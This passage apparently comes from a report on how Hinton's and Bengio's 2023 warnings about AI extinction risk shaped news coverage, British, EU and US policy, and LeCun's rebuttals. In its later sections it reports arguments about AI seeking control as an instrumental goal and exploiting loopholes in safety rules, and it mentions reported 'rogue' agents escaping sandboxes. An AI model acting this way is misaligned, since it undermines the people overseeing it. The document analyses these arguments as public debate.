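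One of Nerlich's five articles counts against the permission claim. On 29 March the Daily Mail devoted 2,040 words to whether AI could destroy humanity, and suggested abandoning its development altogether. The authorities Nerlich singles out include Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, whom the paper called "tech world luminaries". The Mail is a tabloid and may have had little fear of looking foolish. But Nerlich also records that the Financial Times, which has more reputation to lose, published "The dangerous race to God-like AI" on 15 April, about the unsolved problem of giving such systems human values. Both articles appeared before Hinton resigned, though the Financial Times article came after Bengio had signed the pause letter, so he could have influenced it.

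Larger studies have measured what journalists wrote about, with less attention to whom they quoted:

- Roe and Perkins, in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. Horváthová reports that 248 of them, or 37 percent, fell under "impending danger".
- Ryazanov and colleagues (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed 5,846 articles from before and after the chatbot's launch. Afterwards, coverage became more alarmed and centred more on experts and political leaders. To save processing time, they examined only sentences that mention AI explicitly, so a sentence about Hinton's fears could drop out.
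- *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compares news about AI risks in 27 countries. Existential risks appeared in 6.7 percent of the North American coverage and 9.0 percent of the European, while societal risks appeared in 50.9 percent of the North American. An article could count under more than one heading.

None of these studies isolates the laureates' effect on coverage. The second comes closest because it found a shift towards experts, as the permission claim predicts, but its "experts" include many people besides Hinton and Bengio, and reporters would have turned to experts about a new technology anyway. The third makes it hard to argue that extinction dominated the news. Measuring the laureates' effect would require counting articles about extinction each week, recording who appears in each, and comparing the change after 1 May with the general rise in AI coverage.

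Earlier research suggests that an insider's warning stood out because journalists were used to hearing developers praise AI. A study that Horváthová cites found that, in 2018, a third of the sources in British reporting on AI came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities, and that 12 percent of articles mentioned Musk. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles published in three leading American newspapers in the year to June 2022. They found that coverage was generally cautious, but more positive when the only people discussing an AI product were its developers or vendors.

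Reporters continued to rely on industry sources after the warnings. An analysis in Tech Policy Press found that 67 percent of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles on AI from early 2024 worked in commercial technology. Reporters may have listened to Hinton partly because he came from the industry they already turned to for sources, even though he had just left it.

### Journalists' own explanations

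Journalists who discussed the coverage in 2023 mostly talked about the new technology and the business of news. For Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tracked the volume of coverage and interviewed reporters and academics. Online coverage of ChatGPT picked up in January and February, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine and Google announced a rival. Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, blamed the "breathless" tone on shrinking newsrooms and the need for web traffic. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society guessed that journalists were so interested partly because the tool might affect their own work.

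Nobody quoted in the article says that a laureate made the subject respectable. Its writers mention follow-up coverage of Hinton's interview only as an example of the "science-fiction version of the AI story". But they asked about chatbots in general, so their interviewees may never have considered whether Hinton had changed their minds about extinction.

Rothman comes closer to citing Hinton's standing as a reason. When his editor, David Remnick, asked why Hinton was so important, Rothman said that Hinton had kept working on neural networks when nobody thought they would succeed, had "ultimately been proven right", and was now scared. Rothman was appealing to Hinton's track record, the kind of evidence that Goldman thinks may be most useful to a novice. Rothman also said that Hinton had no "real financial skin in the game", and Remnick reminded him that Hinton had made millions from Google.

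Remnick added that people had long known the names of Bill Gates and Steve Jobs but had learned Hinton's "only very recently". Hinton's fame outside his field was therefore partly a result of his warning. In May 2023 many readers had no existing opinion of him to help them judge the warning, so news reports relied on the word "godfather" to give them one.

Such accounts are weak evidence about causes. Rothman was promoting his own profile of Hinton and explaining why he chose Hinton as a subject, not why he took extinction seriously. Looking back, journalists may also prefer to say that a great scientist persuaded them than that the story brought in readers. Martineau's explanation is more credible in this respect because it does not flatter her profession.

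### How Bengio came to feel "lost"

A headline could leave out a laureate's reasons even when the article reported them. The BBC's article of 31 May on its interview with Bengio began by reporting that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. This is a technical reassessment, and it matches his own account of why he changed his mind, but the headline was about his feelings.

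In his essay that August, Bengio wrote that the headline's claim was "a statement I never made, not to the BBC nor to any other media". By his account, he had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people inside the field, especially those like him who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful and good. He explained that he had been changing his mind about whether his work still matched his values.

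His correction does not settle the matter. The BBC quoted the first part of the same sentence and cut the part about doing good. It then quoted him as saying "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going", which Bengio's essay does not mention. If the quotation is accurate, he did use the word "lost", but the BBC added *over his life's work*. "You could say" is also rather hesitant, and he might have been accepting a word the interviewer had offered.

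The News Sniffer website, which archives changes to news articles, recorded nine changes to this one. The BBC kept the same headline but added more of Bengio's reasoning in later versions, including his fear that terrorists or "somebody very angry, psychotic" might get hold of AI, and that people would struggle to stop systems smarter than themselves. It also added that his concerns were "taking a personal toll on him".

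Other outlets went further the same day. LBC's *‘I feel lost’* (2023) and City AM's *AI ‘godfather’ feels ‘lost’ over life's work* open with the same sentence, so they probably shared a source and should not count as separate confirmation. Fortune's headline said Bengio had "regrets over his life's work", but the word "regrets" does not appear in any of its quotations from him. Landymore's *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*, in Futurism, ran under the label "Inventor's Remorse". Even *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, in a newsletter for people who work with AI, reported that he had "expressed regret over his life's work".

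Reports of Hinton's regret changed in a similar way. He had told the New York Times that only a part of him regretted his life's work and, as Fortune noted, that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would otherwise have done it. By the end of May, the BBC was reporting, without the qualification, that he had retired from Google "saying he regretted his work". Rothman, who spent much longer with him, said that Hinton "doesn't regret what he did".

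Bengio described his distress himself. In August 2023, the month he corrected the BBC, he told Time that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realise that his work "may actually be catastrophic". His distress was a consequence of his new forecast, but headline writers made it the main story. Readers need no technical knowledge to follow a story about an inventor who regrets his invention. Regret also makes the warning more credible, because the speaker appears to lose something by giving it. But sceptics can easily dismiss the warning as an emotional reaction, especially if they never learn what changed the forecast.

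Some reports made plainer mistakes by grouping the laureates together. The BBC reported that Hinton had signed the same warnings as Bengio, although Hinton had not signed the pause letter. Fortune wrote that all three "godfathers" were now telling the industry to slow down, but later in the same article it quoted one of the three, LeCun, asking why anyone would slow down.

### The credentials since 2023

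The nickname was still in use in October 2023, when Bengio discussed "attention-grabbing headlines about AI" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists interview *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023).

Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize gave writers a stronger credential, but some have applied it to the wrong period or the wrong people. The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes "another Nobel Prize winner, Geoffrey Hinton" announcing in May 2023 that he would leave Google. Such shorthand is common, but readers could easily conclude that he already had the prize when he gave his warning. The paper also says he left mainly because he wanted to criticise Google, a motive he had denied at the time. Information Age's *Yoshua Bengio* calls all three Turing Award laureates Nobel Prize winners.

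Both men continued to sign public statements, including an October 2025 call from the Future of Life Institute to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon also signed, so the laureates shared a list with celebrities, as they had in January 2015.

The same warning can also be reported as news several times. In an interview with the Wall Street Journal in autumn 2025, Bengio said that building machines much smarter than people, with their own drive to preserve themselves, was "like creating a competitor to humanity". Fortune (2025) and Futurism both published articles based on the interview that October, and Fortune used the quotation again in May 2026. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* identified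 him by his citations instead of calling him a "godfather". A reader who has already taken the interview into account should treat each retelling as no new evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1), whatever credential is in the headline.

Bengio's warnings also became less informative with repetition. In 2023 he surprised people by raising the alarm. By 2025 they expected it of him, so another warning without new findings was closer to one from a habitual campaigner. Editors evidently still thought readers would click on it, which suggests that the label had kept its commercial value.

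In January 2026 Bengio unexpectedly told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, because his research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest safety risks. He could still consider the danger serious, since companies might not adopt the solution. But four months later the magazine republished his older remark about a competitor to humanity.

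## How governments and legislatures used the warnings

When ministers and parliamentary committees mentioned the warnings in 2023, they usually cited the Statement on AI Risk and attributed it to unnamed experts. Newspapers were more interested in individuals and wrote about Hinton as the "godfather of AI".

Officials can support the permission claim by naming Hinton or Bengio, citing a statement they signed, or explaining that one of the two changed an official's mind. Such an explanation would be by far the best evidence, but the main British and European official texts of 2023 do not contain one. A citation of the statement is much weaker evidence of the laureates' influence, because hundreds of other people also signed it, including the heads of AI companies.

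### British policy before the warnings

Human extinction had appeared in British official publications long before 2023. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report for 2014 included *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter in which the Oxford researchers Beckstead and Ord (2014) urged policymakers to consider unlikely dangers that could cause the "premature extinction of humanity". They were outside contributors and did not speak for the government, but the adviser evidently was not embarrassed to publish their chapter.

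*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes how Boris Johnson, then prime minister, joked about the subject at the UN General Assembly in 2019. He asked whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". His government did nothing about such risks at the time, but two years later a section at the end of its national AI strategy proposed future work on catastrophic risks.

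On 29 March 2023 the UK Government published a white paper on AI regulation. It proposed a central team to watch for dangers that no single regulator covers, including "high impact but low probability" risks such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or causes similar biosecurity problems, and "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. The government did not propose to act on such risks yet. It considered it "premature" to regulate large language models specifically, because doing so might stifle innovation.

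Bengio signed the pause letter on the day the white paper came out, and CBS had aired its interview with Hinton four days earlier. Neither man can have had much influence on the white paper, which the government had been promising since 2021. A Cambridge researcher quoted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called the wording "encouraging" and offered to advise on putting it into practice. Academics in this field had been giving evidence to Parliament since at least 2016, and they are a more likely source of the wording than Hinton or Bengio.

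Officials were therefore willing to write about existential risk without a Turing Award winner's backing. But they gave it one sentence in a long document about economic growth, where few voters would see it. Any effect Hinton and Bengio had was on how much attention the prime minister gave the subject in public.

### Downing Street in May and June 2023

Rishi Sunak's government changed its emphasis in less than three months.

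| Date in 2023 | Step by the British government | Warnings already public |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | published the white paper | Hinton's CBS interview, the pause letter |
| 24 April | announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models | no important additions |
| 24 May | Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Hinton's departure from Google, Bengio's essay on rogue AIs |
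| 7 June | announced an international summit on AI safety | the Statement on AI Risk |
| 18 June | named Ian Hogarth as head of the taskforce | no important additions |

Hinton's resignation cannot have prompted the £100 million for the taskforce, because the government announced the money a week before news of the resignation broke. The taskforce was first meant to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models, the large systems such as GPT-4 that companies adapt to many uses. The government shifted the taskforce's focus towards safety in June, and the warnings could have contributed to that change.

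Hogarth, the new head, was a technology investor who had signed the pause letter and written the Financial Times essay on "God-like AI" that appeared in April. Hinton's resignation may have made it easier for Sunak to appoint him, but Hogarth had already formed his opinions by then.

The meeting of 24 May, six days before the Statement on AI Risk, is the best evidence that company leaders mattered more than laureates. Sunak and the three executives said in a joint statement (UK Government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023) that they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". According to Ritchie and colleagues, the executives talked about how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had unsuccessfully suggested a London summit on the ethics of AI.

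But according to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*, it was Sunak who raised the risks, surprising the executives after a polite conversation about what AI could do for the British economy. He was already interested when they arrived. He could have got the idea from Hinton's resignation three weeks earlier, from his advisers, or from using ChatGPT, and we can't tell which from the order of events.

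*UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK Government's announcement of 7 June, alluded to the Statement on AI Risk. It said that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before that AI might endanger humanity in the way pandemics or nuclear weapons could, but it identified none of them as signatories. It named the three companies whose heads Sunak had met and quoted Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei praising the summit. Much of the announcement concerned investment, including the 50,000 jobs in Britain's AI sector and a new European headquarters for the American firm Palantir.

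The statement was eight days old by then. Eight days is a short time to conceive an international summit and co-ordinate it with the White House, so Sunak's officials had probably started before the statement appeared. They could still use it to present the summit as a response to what experts had just said.

Matt Clifford, an investor who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, later explained the decision to MPs on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He called the summer of 2023 "the calm before the storm" and expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost between 10 and 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, on which OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million. He said that more investment had so far produced more capable systems, but that not even their creators could predict what a new one would be able to do. Almost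 anyone would then be able to use it, including people who wished Britain harm.

Clifford did not cite any scientist's warning as a reason for the summit. This is only weak evidence that the warnings had no influence, because a government representative would rather describe a considered judgement than admit that a famous scientist had alarmed the prime minister. But his reasons are specific, and they would have been good ones even if Hinton had stayed at Google. They also overlap with Hinton's and Bengio's reasons for changing their minds, since all three were reacting to how quickly the same systems had improved.

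The UK Government's public emphasis on the danger seems to have changed much more than its estimate of it. In March 2023 officials mentioned a similar risk in a box on risk assessment and gave it a "low probability". In October a government paper on the future of the most advanced systems found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat, but added that many experts thought it "highly unlikely". Sunak warned in a speech the same month that "humanity could lose control of AI completely", though he too described this as extreme and unlikely, according to ITPro Today. This suggests that the warnings did more to make the danger acceptable for officials to discuss in public than to convince them it was more likely.

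### The Commons committee's "existential challenge"

*The governance of artificial intelligence*, an interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was published on 31 August 2023. The committee had opened its inquiry in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The report lists twelve challenges for governing AI, starting with bias and privacy and ending with the "existential challenge", which it summarises cautiously: "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life".

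The MPs cite the Statement on AI Risk in a footnote. In the main text they mention existential risks that "researchers and developers" had highlighted in May, and say that people disagree about whether those risks are realistic. They do not name Hinton or Bengio anywhere in the report. Neither man was among the 24 witnesses or sent written evidence.

They rely on other people to make the case for concern:

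- Ian Hogarth, whom they quote on an AI that might bring about the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race".
- Matt Clifford, who expected that models might within two years pose threats that could "kill many humans, not all humans". The MPs present this as support for Hogarth's scenario, although Clifford had explicitly stopped short of extinction.
- Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and the Cambridge researcher Richard Moulange, who described how AI might help people make new biological weapons or undermine nuclear deterrence.
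- Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, who thought such predictions could come true and suggested the international control of nuclear weapons as a model.
- Michael Cohen, a doctoral student who worked with Osborne. He asked the MPs to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would really kill everyone. If every country understood what it did, he said, there would be no space race to reach it.

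On 25 January 2023, Osborne, a professor, and Cohen, a student, discussed the end of humanity in public evidence to Members of Parliament. This was two months before Hinton's interview with CBS, and neither Hinton nor Bengio had yet spoken about the subject that year.

For the other side, the MPs quote Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, who complained that talk of superhuman AI "takes the oxygen out of the room" for other discussions, and the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, who suggested that what sounds like bad science fiction may be just that. The MPs' own view was closer to Pineau's. Early in the report they warn against treating AI as "a form of magic" or as something that creates sentient machines that can improve themselves.

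The absence of Hinton and Bengio from this passage weakens the permission claim. MPs who were afraid of looking foolish had good reason to mention the two Turing Award winners, but they cited an investor, a government adviser and their own witnesses instead. By August the subject may no longer have needed defending, partly because of the laureates. Committees also prefer to quote evidence given to Parliament and people who hold official posts, as Hogarth and Clifford then did. Both explanations are reasonable, but they leave no evidence of the laureates' influence in the record, so that influence should get little credit.

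The MPs also wrote that politicians cannot responsibly ignore "AI leaders" who call for regulation, but that firms with an advantage sometimes use regulation to keep out rivals. They did not distinguish the companies from the laureates, although there is less reason to suspect the laureates of this motive. They were unconvinced that anyone could enforce a pause, and they asked for an AI bill mainly because an election was approaching and European law might otherwise become the standard.

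### The House of Lords and a conversation with Hinton

Five months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) concluded that wider concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". The committee accused the government of having "pivoted too far" towards a narrow idea of AI safety, and wanted more attention to business opportunities, copyright and near-term harms.

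They defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in financial damage, and thought one was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. They asked for mandatory safety tests on the riskiest models, which Sunak had not proposed.

The peers disagreed with the laureates less than the word "exaggerated" suggests. They studied the three years to early 2027, and neither laureate's 2023 forecast began before 2028. Someone could accept both laureates' timelines and still agree that extinction before 2027 was very unlikely. But the peers' forecast did not fully justify their advice about priorities, since preparations for a danger in 2030 might have to begin in 2024.

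When the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger objected that it gave existential risk seven of its 259 paragraphs. His speech (Strasburger, 2024, in *Large Language Models and Generative AI*) is the clearest case of a legislator using Hinton's standing. He introduced Hinton as a "godfather" of AI who had just won a Nobel Prize and had left Google to be free to warn the world. Strasburger said that when they talked in the House some months before, he had asked Hinton for the good news, and Hinton had thought about it and replied, "It's a good time to be 76".

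Strasburger had just told his colleagues that AI systems might eliminate or enslave humanity, and he was plainly worried that they would decide he was "off with the fairies". He first cited the committee's own report, in which the peers had conceded a "non-zero likelihood" of existential risk, though not within three years. He then cited Hinton. A year and a half after the warnings, a legislator did use a laureate to protect his credibility, but he treated an official document as at least as useful for that purpose. He did not say that Hinton had changed his mind, and he was a backbench peer asking a minister for reassurance, with no power to make policy.

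### Brussels and Washington

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was the most prominent official to quote the Statement on AI Risk in full, in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. The official French text, *Discours sur l'état de l'Union 2023 de la Présidente von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023), presents it as a warning from hundreds of leading AI "developers, academics and experts", in the English wording reported by ANSA (2023). She named none of them. She added that AI was advancing faster than even its developers had anticipated, the same reason Hinton and Bengio had given for changing their minds.

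She then made three proposals. The first was to finish the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had put forward in 2021, so the warning added urgency to an existing policy. The second was to open Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups, which has little to do with the risk of extinction. The third was to create a global body to advise on AI's risks and benefits, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. This third proposal is the most likely to have been influenced by the statement, though she wanted the panel to include technology companies as well as scientists.

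Her speech shows that the head of a major institution could say "extinction" to a parliament without apology. It is weaker evidence that Hinton and Bengio made this possible, because she listed developers first and so drew on the authority of companies as much as that of universities.

American officials also turned first to the companies. On 4 May 2023, three days after the news of Hinton's departure, the White House met the leaders of Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the Commons committee notes. Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May.

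Bengio testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July, alongside Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had argued for years that people could lose control of AI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Bengio repeated his shortened forecast for human-level AI and asked for national and international regulation, much more research on safety, and work on defences against rogue AI systems. His testimony put a Turing Award winner's support for the argument about loss of control on the record in Congress, but nobody can separate his effect on the senators from that of the other two witnesses. LeCun gave a different Senate committee a more reassuring view that September.

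Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, also held a series of closed forums on AI for senators. The guests at the first, on 13 September, included Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, but not Hinton or Bengio. Bengio attended one in December on risk and "doomsday scenarios". The guest lists fit the view that company leaders had better access than scientists, but they don't show who persuaded whom, because the discussions were private.

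The White House concentrated on harms that were easier to observe. According to Ritchie and colleagues, President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, but also required developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests. Quartz reported that Vice-President Kamala Harris, in London for the summit, asked governments to address "the full spectrum" of AI risks, not only existential ones.

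Officials in London and Washington had read the same warnings from Hinton and Bengio and had seen the same chatbots, but Sunak talked about losing control of AI and Biden's staff mostly did not. Something local must explain the difference, and the obvious candidates are Sunak's personal interest, the advisers he chose, and his wish to find Britain a leading role in a field where American companies were far ahead.

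### Bengio's international report

Bengio got a more lasting role at the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers from all 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, agreed to commission a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it.

Clifford told MPs the following week that it had been "an achievement for the UK to persuade" Bengio, whom he described as "arguably the godfather of AI", and he compared Bengio's Turing prize to a Nobel. A British representative was giving Bengio's credentials as the reason the choice mattered, which is good evidence that officials valued his reputation. But they had called the summit months earlier, so his reputation helped them carry out a policy and does not explain why they adopted it.

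The report was meant to bring countries closer to agreement about what AI could do before they argued about policy. Clifford said the IPCC had inspired it, though he was careful about the comparison. Governments would nominate experts, mostly academics from outside government, and a small team of British civil servants would support them. Governments that distrust each other need a chair whose competence none of them can easily question, and a university professor was a safer choice than the head of an AI company.

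Bengio's warnings made him a less obvious choice to chair the International AI Safety Report. He had said publicly that AI might destroy the world, so he was not neutral about the evidence, and sceptics could dismiss the whole report as his opinion. That is harder to do because the other experts came from many countries and the report makes no policy recommendations.

Bengio presented an interim version at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The first full edition, renamed the *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025, with contributions from about 100 experts. The report records a disagreement about whether people will lose control of AI, the question for which Bengio is best known, and his own position is one of several in it. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve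 attention.

A second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi. By then Sunak had been out of office for a year and a half, and the organisers of the 2025 Paris summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title. Britain's Labour government had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues found in July 2025 that it had not yet delivered them. Officials had become less enthusiastic about AI safety, but Bengio still had a regular way to present the evidence to them.

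## Yann LeCun's dissent and the views of other AI researchers

LeCun, who knew the technology as well as Hinton and Bengio did, gave anyone who wanted to doubt their warnings an expert reason to do so. Lambert reports that on 2 April 2023 LeCun called an AI takeover "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily".

LeCun agreed with Hinton and Bengio on more than the headlines suggested. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, according to Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). But he said that this would not happen soon, that such machines would not want to take over, and that engineers would be able to make them safe. He also thought talk of extinction was harmful because it helped large companies restrict open research.

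### LeCun's arguments and the replies

A large language model learns by filling in missing words. LeCun thinks this makes models so fluent that people overestimate them. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), his written evidence to a US Senate committee, admitted that their success had surprised him but said that they had limited ability to reason. He wrote that no domestic robot could yet clear a table after dinner and load the dishwasher, chores that children pick up easily. He believes that babies and animals understand how the world works in a way that current AI does not. He has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to build "world models", systems meant to grasp their surroundings and predict what will happen next. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end.

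Hinton told Lambert that ChatGPT does understand what it says. He rejected the idea that a system must act on the physical world to understand it, which he called "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who cannot act on black holes. That is a good reply to the claim that action is necessary, but it does not show that text alone can teach a machine as much as experience can. Hinton himself said that handling objects changes a person's understanding of them a lot, and he expected future systems to handle objects through robots.

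Bengio used to agree with LeCun. In a 2017 TED talk he told his audience to set aside their fears because machines were still very far from mastering the world as a two-year-old does. Then ChatGPT made what he called an "incredible jump" without any major scientific advance. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio granted that chatbots still reasoned and planned worse than people. But AlphaGo already planned better than people at Go, and he thought a single breakthrough might combine its planning with a chatbot's knowledge. He argued that nobody could be sure this was decades away, and that governments need years to prepare laws and treaties.

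LeCun has since qualified his view of what AI can do. At a press conference in Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). These are large exceptions, given that he told senators in 2023 that the models could hardly reason. He may still be right about AI's limits in the physical world. But Bengio argues that an AI could become dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it matched the best people at AI research. Its developers could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, which would quickly improve AI in other areas, including robotics.

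LeCun's second argument is that an intelligent machine would not necessarily seek power. He told reporters in Paris that the fear of a takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", and that any AI would run in a data centre with an off switch. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence brings ambition, but Hinton and Bengio argue that an AI might seek control merely as a step towards some other goal. Bengio adds that a few people might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself, because they value intelligence above humanity. Hinton told Lambert that by the time people wanted to use the off switch, they would be "completely dependent" on the machine.

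LeCun therefore needs to show that engineers can choose goals that do not lead an AI to seek control. He thinks they will learn to do this gradually. In 1930, he says, nobody could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one, yet engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable. He proposes AI systems that act only to satisfy objectives set by people, including guardrails. Language models do not work this way, so he thinks their faults reveal little about the systems that will follow. In Seoul he said that progress would come gradually in many fields and that an all-powerful AI could not suddenly appear.

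Bengio told Lambert that "the whole experience in deep learning" contradicts this plan, because it is very hard to write down exactly what you want and the AI finds loopholes. He explains the difficulty in his 2024 essay. Suppose developers give an AI a goal and a safety rule, written in ordinary language. If the goal is easy to achieve under every reading of the rule, there is no problem. If it is hard, the AI will look for a reading that permits what it needs to do, as companies do with the law. Legislators can close loopholes after companies find them, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to correct a machine smarter than they are.

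The two men's disagreement about safety depends largely on those chances. A turbojet failure may kill everyone on board, but engineers can still study the wreckage. If AI improves slowly, its early failures will be small and LeCun's turbojet analogy is fair. If one jump takes it beyond human control, there may be no second attempt. LeCun also says that developers who find a design unsafe will not build it, which assumes that they can tell it is unsafe and that they can stop despite competition. Bengio cites thalidomide and climate change as cases where drug and fossil fuel companies profited from risks that others bore.

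By autumn 2026 the two sides had real incidents to argue about. In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun attributed recent cases of "rogue" AI agents to leaks in sandboxes, the isolated computing environments where developers run them. If he is right, developers can fix the problem with ordinary engineering. However, a leak explains only how an agent could get out, not why it did.

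LeCun's last argument is that governments alarmed by the risk of extinction will restrict research and the free release of AI models, which he fears will leave a few companies in control of the systems through which people get their information. Bengio shares some of this fear. He told Business Insider in November 2023 that the concentration of power was "the number two problem" after existential risk. But he thinks elected governments, not company heads, should decide when a model is too dangerous to publish, because a developer cannot fix a weakness in a model that others have already copied. He compares the decision to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus.

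LeCun answers that good people will have better AI than bad people. Bengio replies that an attacker may still have the advantage, since someone could release an engineered virus long before defenders found a cure. Both men qualify their views on openness. LeCun told the Senate that not every model "can or should be open sourced", and Bengio wrote that releasing current models might do more good than harm.

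### The three laureates in the press

Reporters often presented the debate as a disagreement among three old friends. Taylor's Fortune article began with a survey of 119 chief executives, 42 percent of whom thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. It then introduced LeCun under the heading "A 'godfather of A.I.' begs to differ", using the nickname that had also made Hinton's warning newsworthy.

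Lambert's longer profile in the New Statesman explained more of the reasoning on each side and included less famous researchers. Roger Grosse, a colleague of Hinton's in Toronto, thought the risks were "past the point" where anyone could dismiss them out of hand. David Barber of University College London had heard the arguments but had no "visceral sense" of them. Michael Luck of King's College London thought bias and ethics were more pressing.

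Lambert also asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his own position. Hinton replied that LeCun thought it was rubbish, and that everything depended on whether ChatGPT understood what it said. His answer covers LeCun's argument about language models but not those about control, engineering and open research.

LeCun could be unfair too. After Hinton's Cambridge lecture he wrote that "Geoff only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago", but Hinton had doubted in 2015 that people could control a cleverer machine. LeCun's criticism that Hinton's predictions about jobs had been "totally wrong" was more reasonable, since Goldman tells novices to look at an expert's track record. Still, predictions about jobs are not closely related to the question of extinction.

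Bengio thinks people exaggerate his disagreement with LeCun. According to GZERO Media, he says that they both consider the danger possible but differ on when it might arrive and how well industry could contain it. Their agreement that the danger is possible is very weak, since LeCun has compared the risk to an asteroid strike. But both expect machines to surpass people, and Bengio told Business Insider that LeCun had accepted a range of a few years to a few decades for human-level AI.

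### "Ammunition" for lobbyists

The quarrel became more public in the last days of October 2023, just before the summit at Bletchley Park. The week before, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts had proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to VentureBeat. LeCun then replied to another user on X with a long post, which a commenter copied in full to the forum thread *Regulate Us!*. He accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" to capture regulation of the industry. He told the user that "You, Geoff, and Yoshua are giving ammunition" to those who wanted to ban open AI research.

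Much of the post was about regulation, which LeCun thought should apply to products and not to research, because restricting research implied that the researchers were reckless or evil. He also wrote that "very few" academic colleagues believed the doomsday scenarios, and called Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell "singular-but-vocal exceptions". The Decoder reported both this claim and the accusation, but named Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI in place of Amodei.

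That week Andrew Ng, who in 2015 had compared such worries to overpopulation on Mars, made a harsher charge, that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Hinton answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which does not fit a conspiracy of technology companies. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes LeCun's reply that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business.

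LeCun's word "inadvertently" shows that he was not accusing his friends of lying. He told Ng's supporters that some company leaders were "genuinely worried", although he thought they were wrong and had an "unwarranted superiority complex". In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2 November 2023), Bengio answered that LeCun could not know there was no problem, because "nobody knows", and that it was dangerous to claim there was none without strong evidence.

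LeCun and Bengio each want the other to carry the burden of proof. LeCun thinks it unreasonable to ask for proof that a machine is safe before anyone has designed it, while Bengio objects to building the machine before anyone knows how to make it safe. Their disagreement is partly about how much risk society should accept in the meantime, so more evidence about today's chatbots would not settle it.

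The charge about ammunition also has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because an accurate warning can still help a company that wants to keep out rivals. The charge is more useful as evidence about the permission claim. LeCun had good reason to want Hinton and Bengio ignored, yet he complained that their warnings were helping to change policy. He may have exaggerated their influence, and he gave no example of an official they had persuaded, but he plainly did not think that the company leaders would have been as effective without them.

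### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Bengio had already debated the question on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against.

| Audience vote | For the motion | Against |
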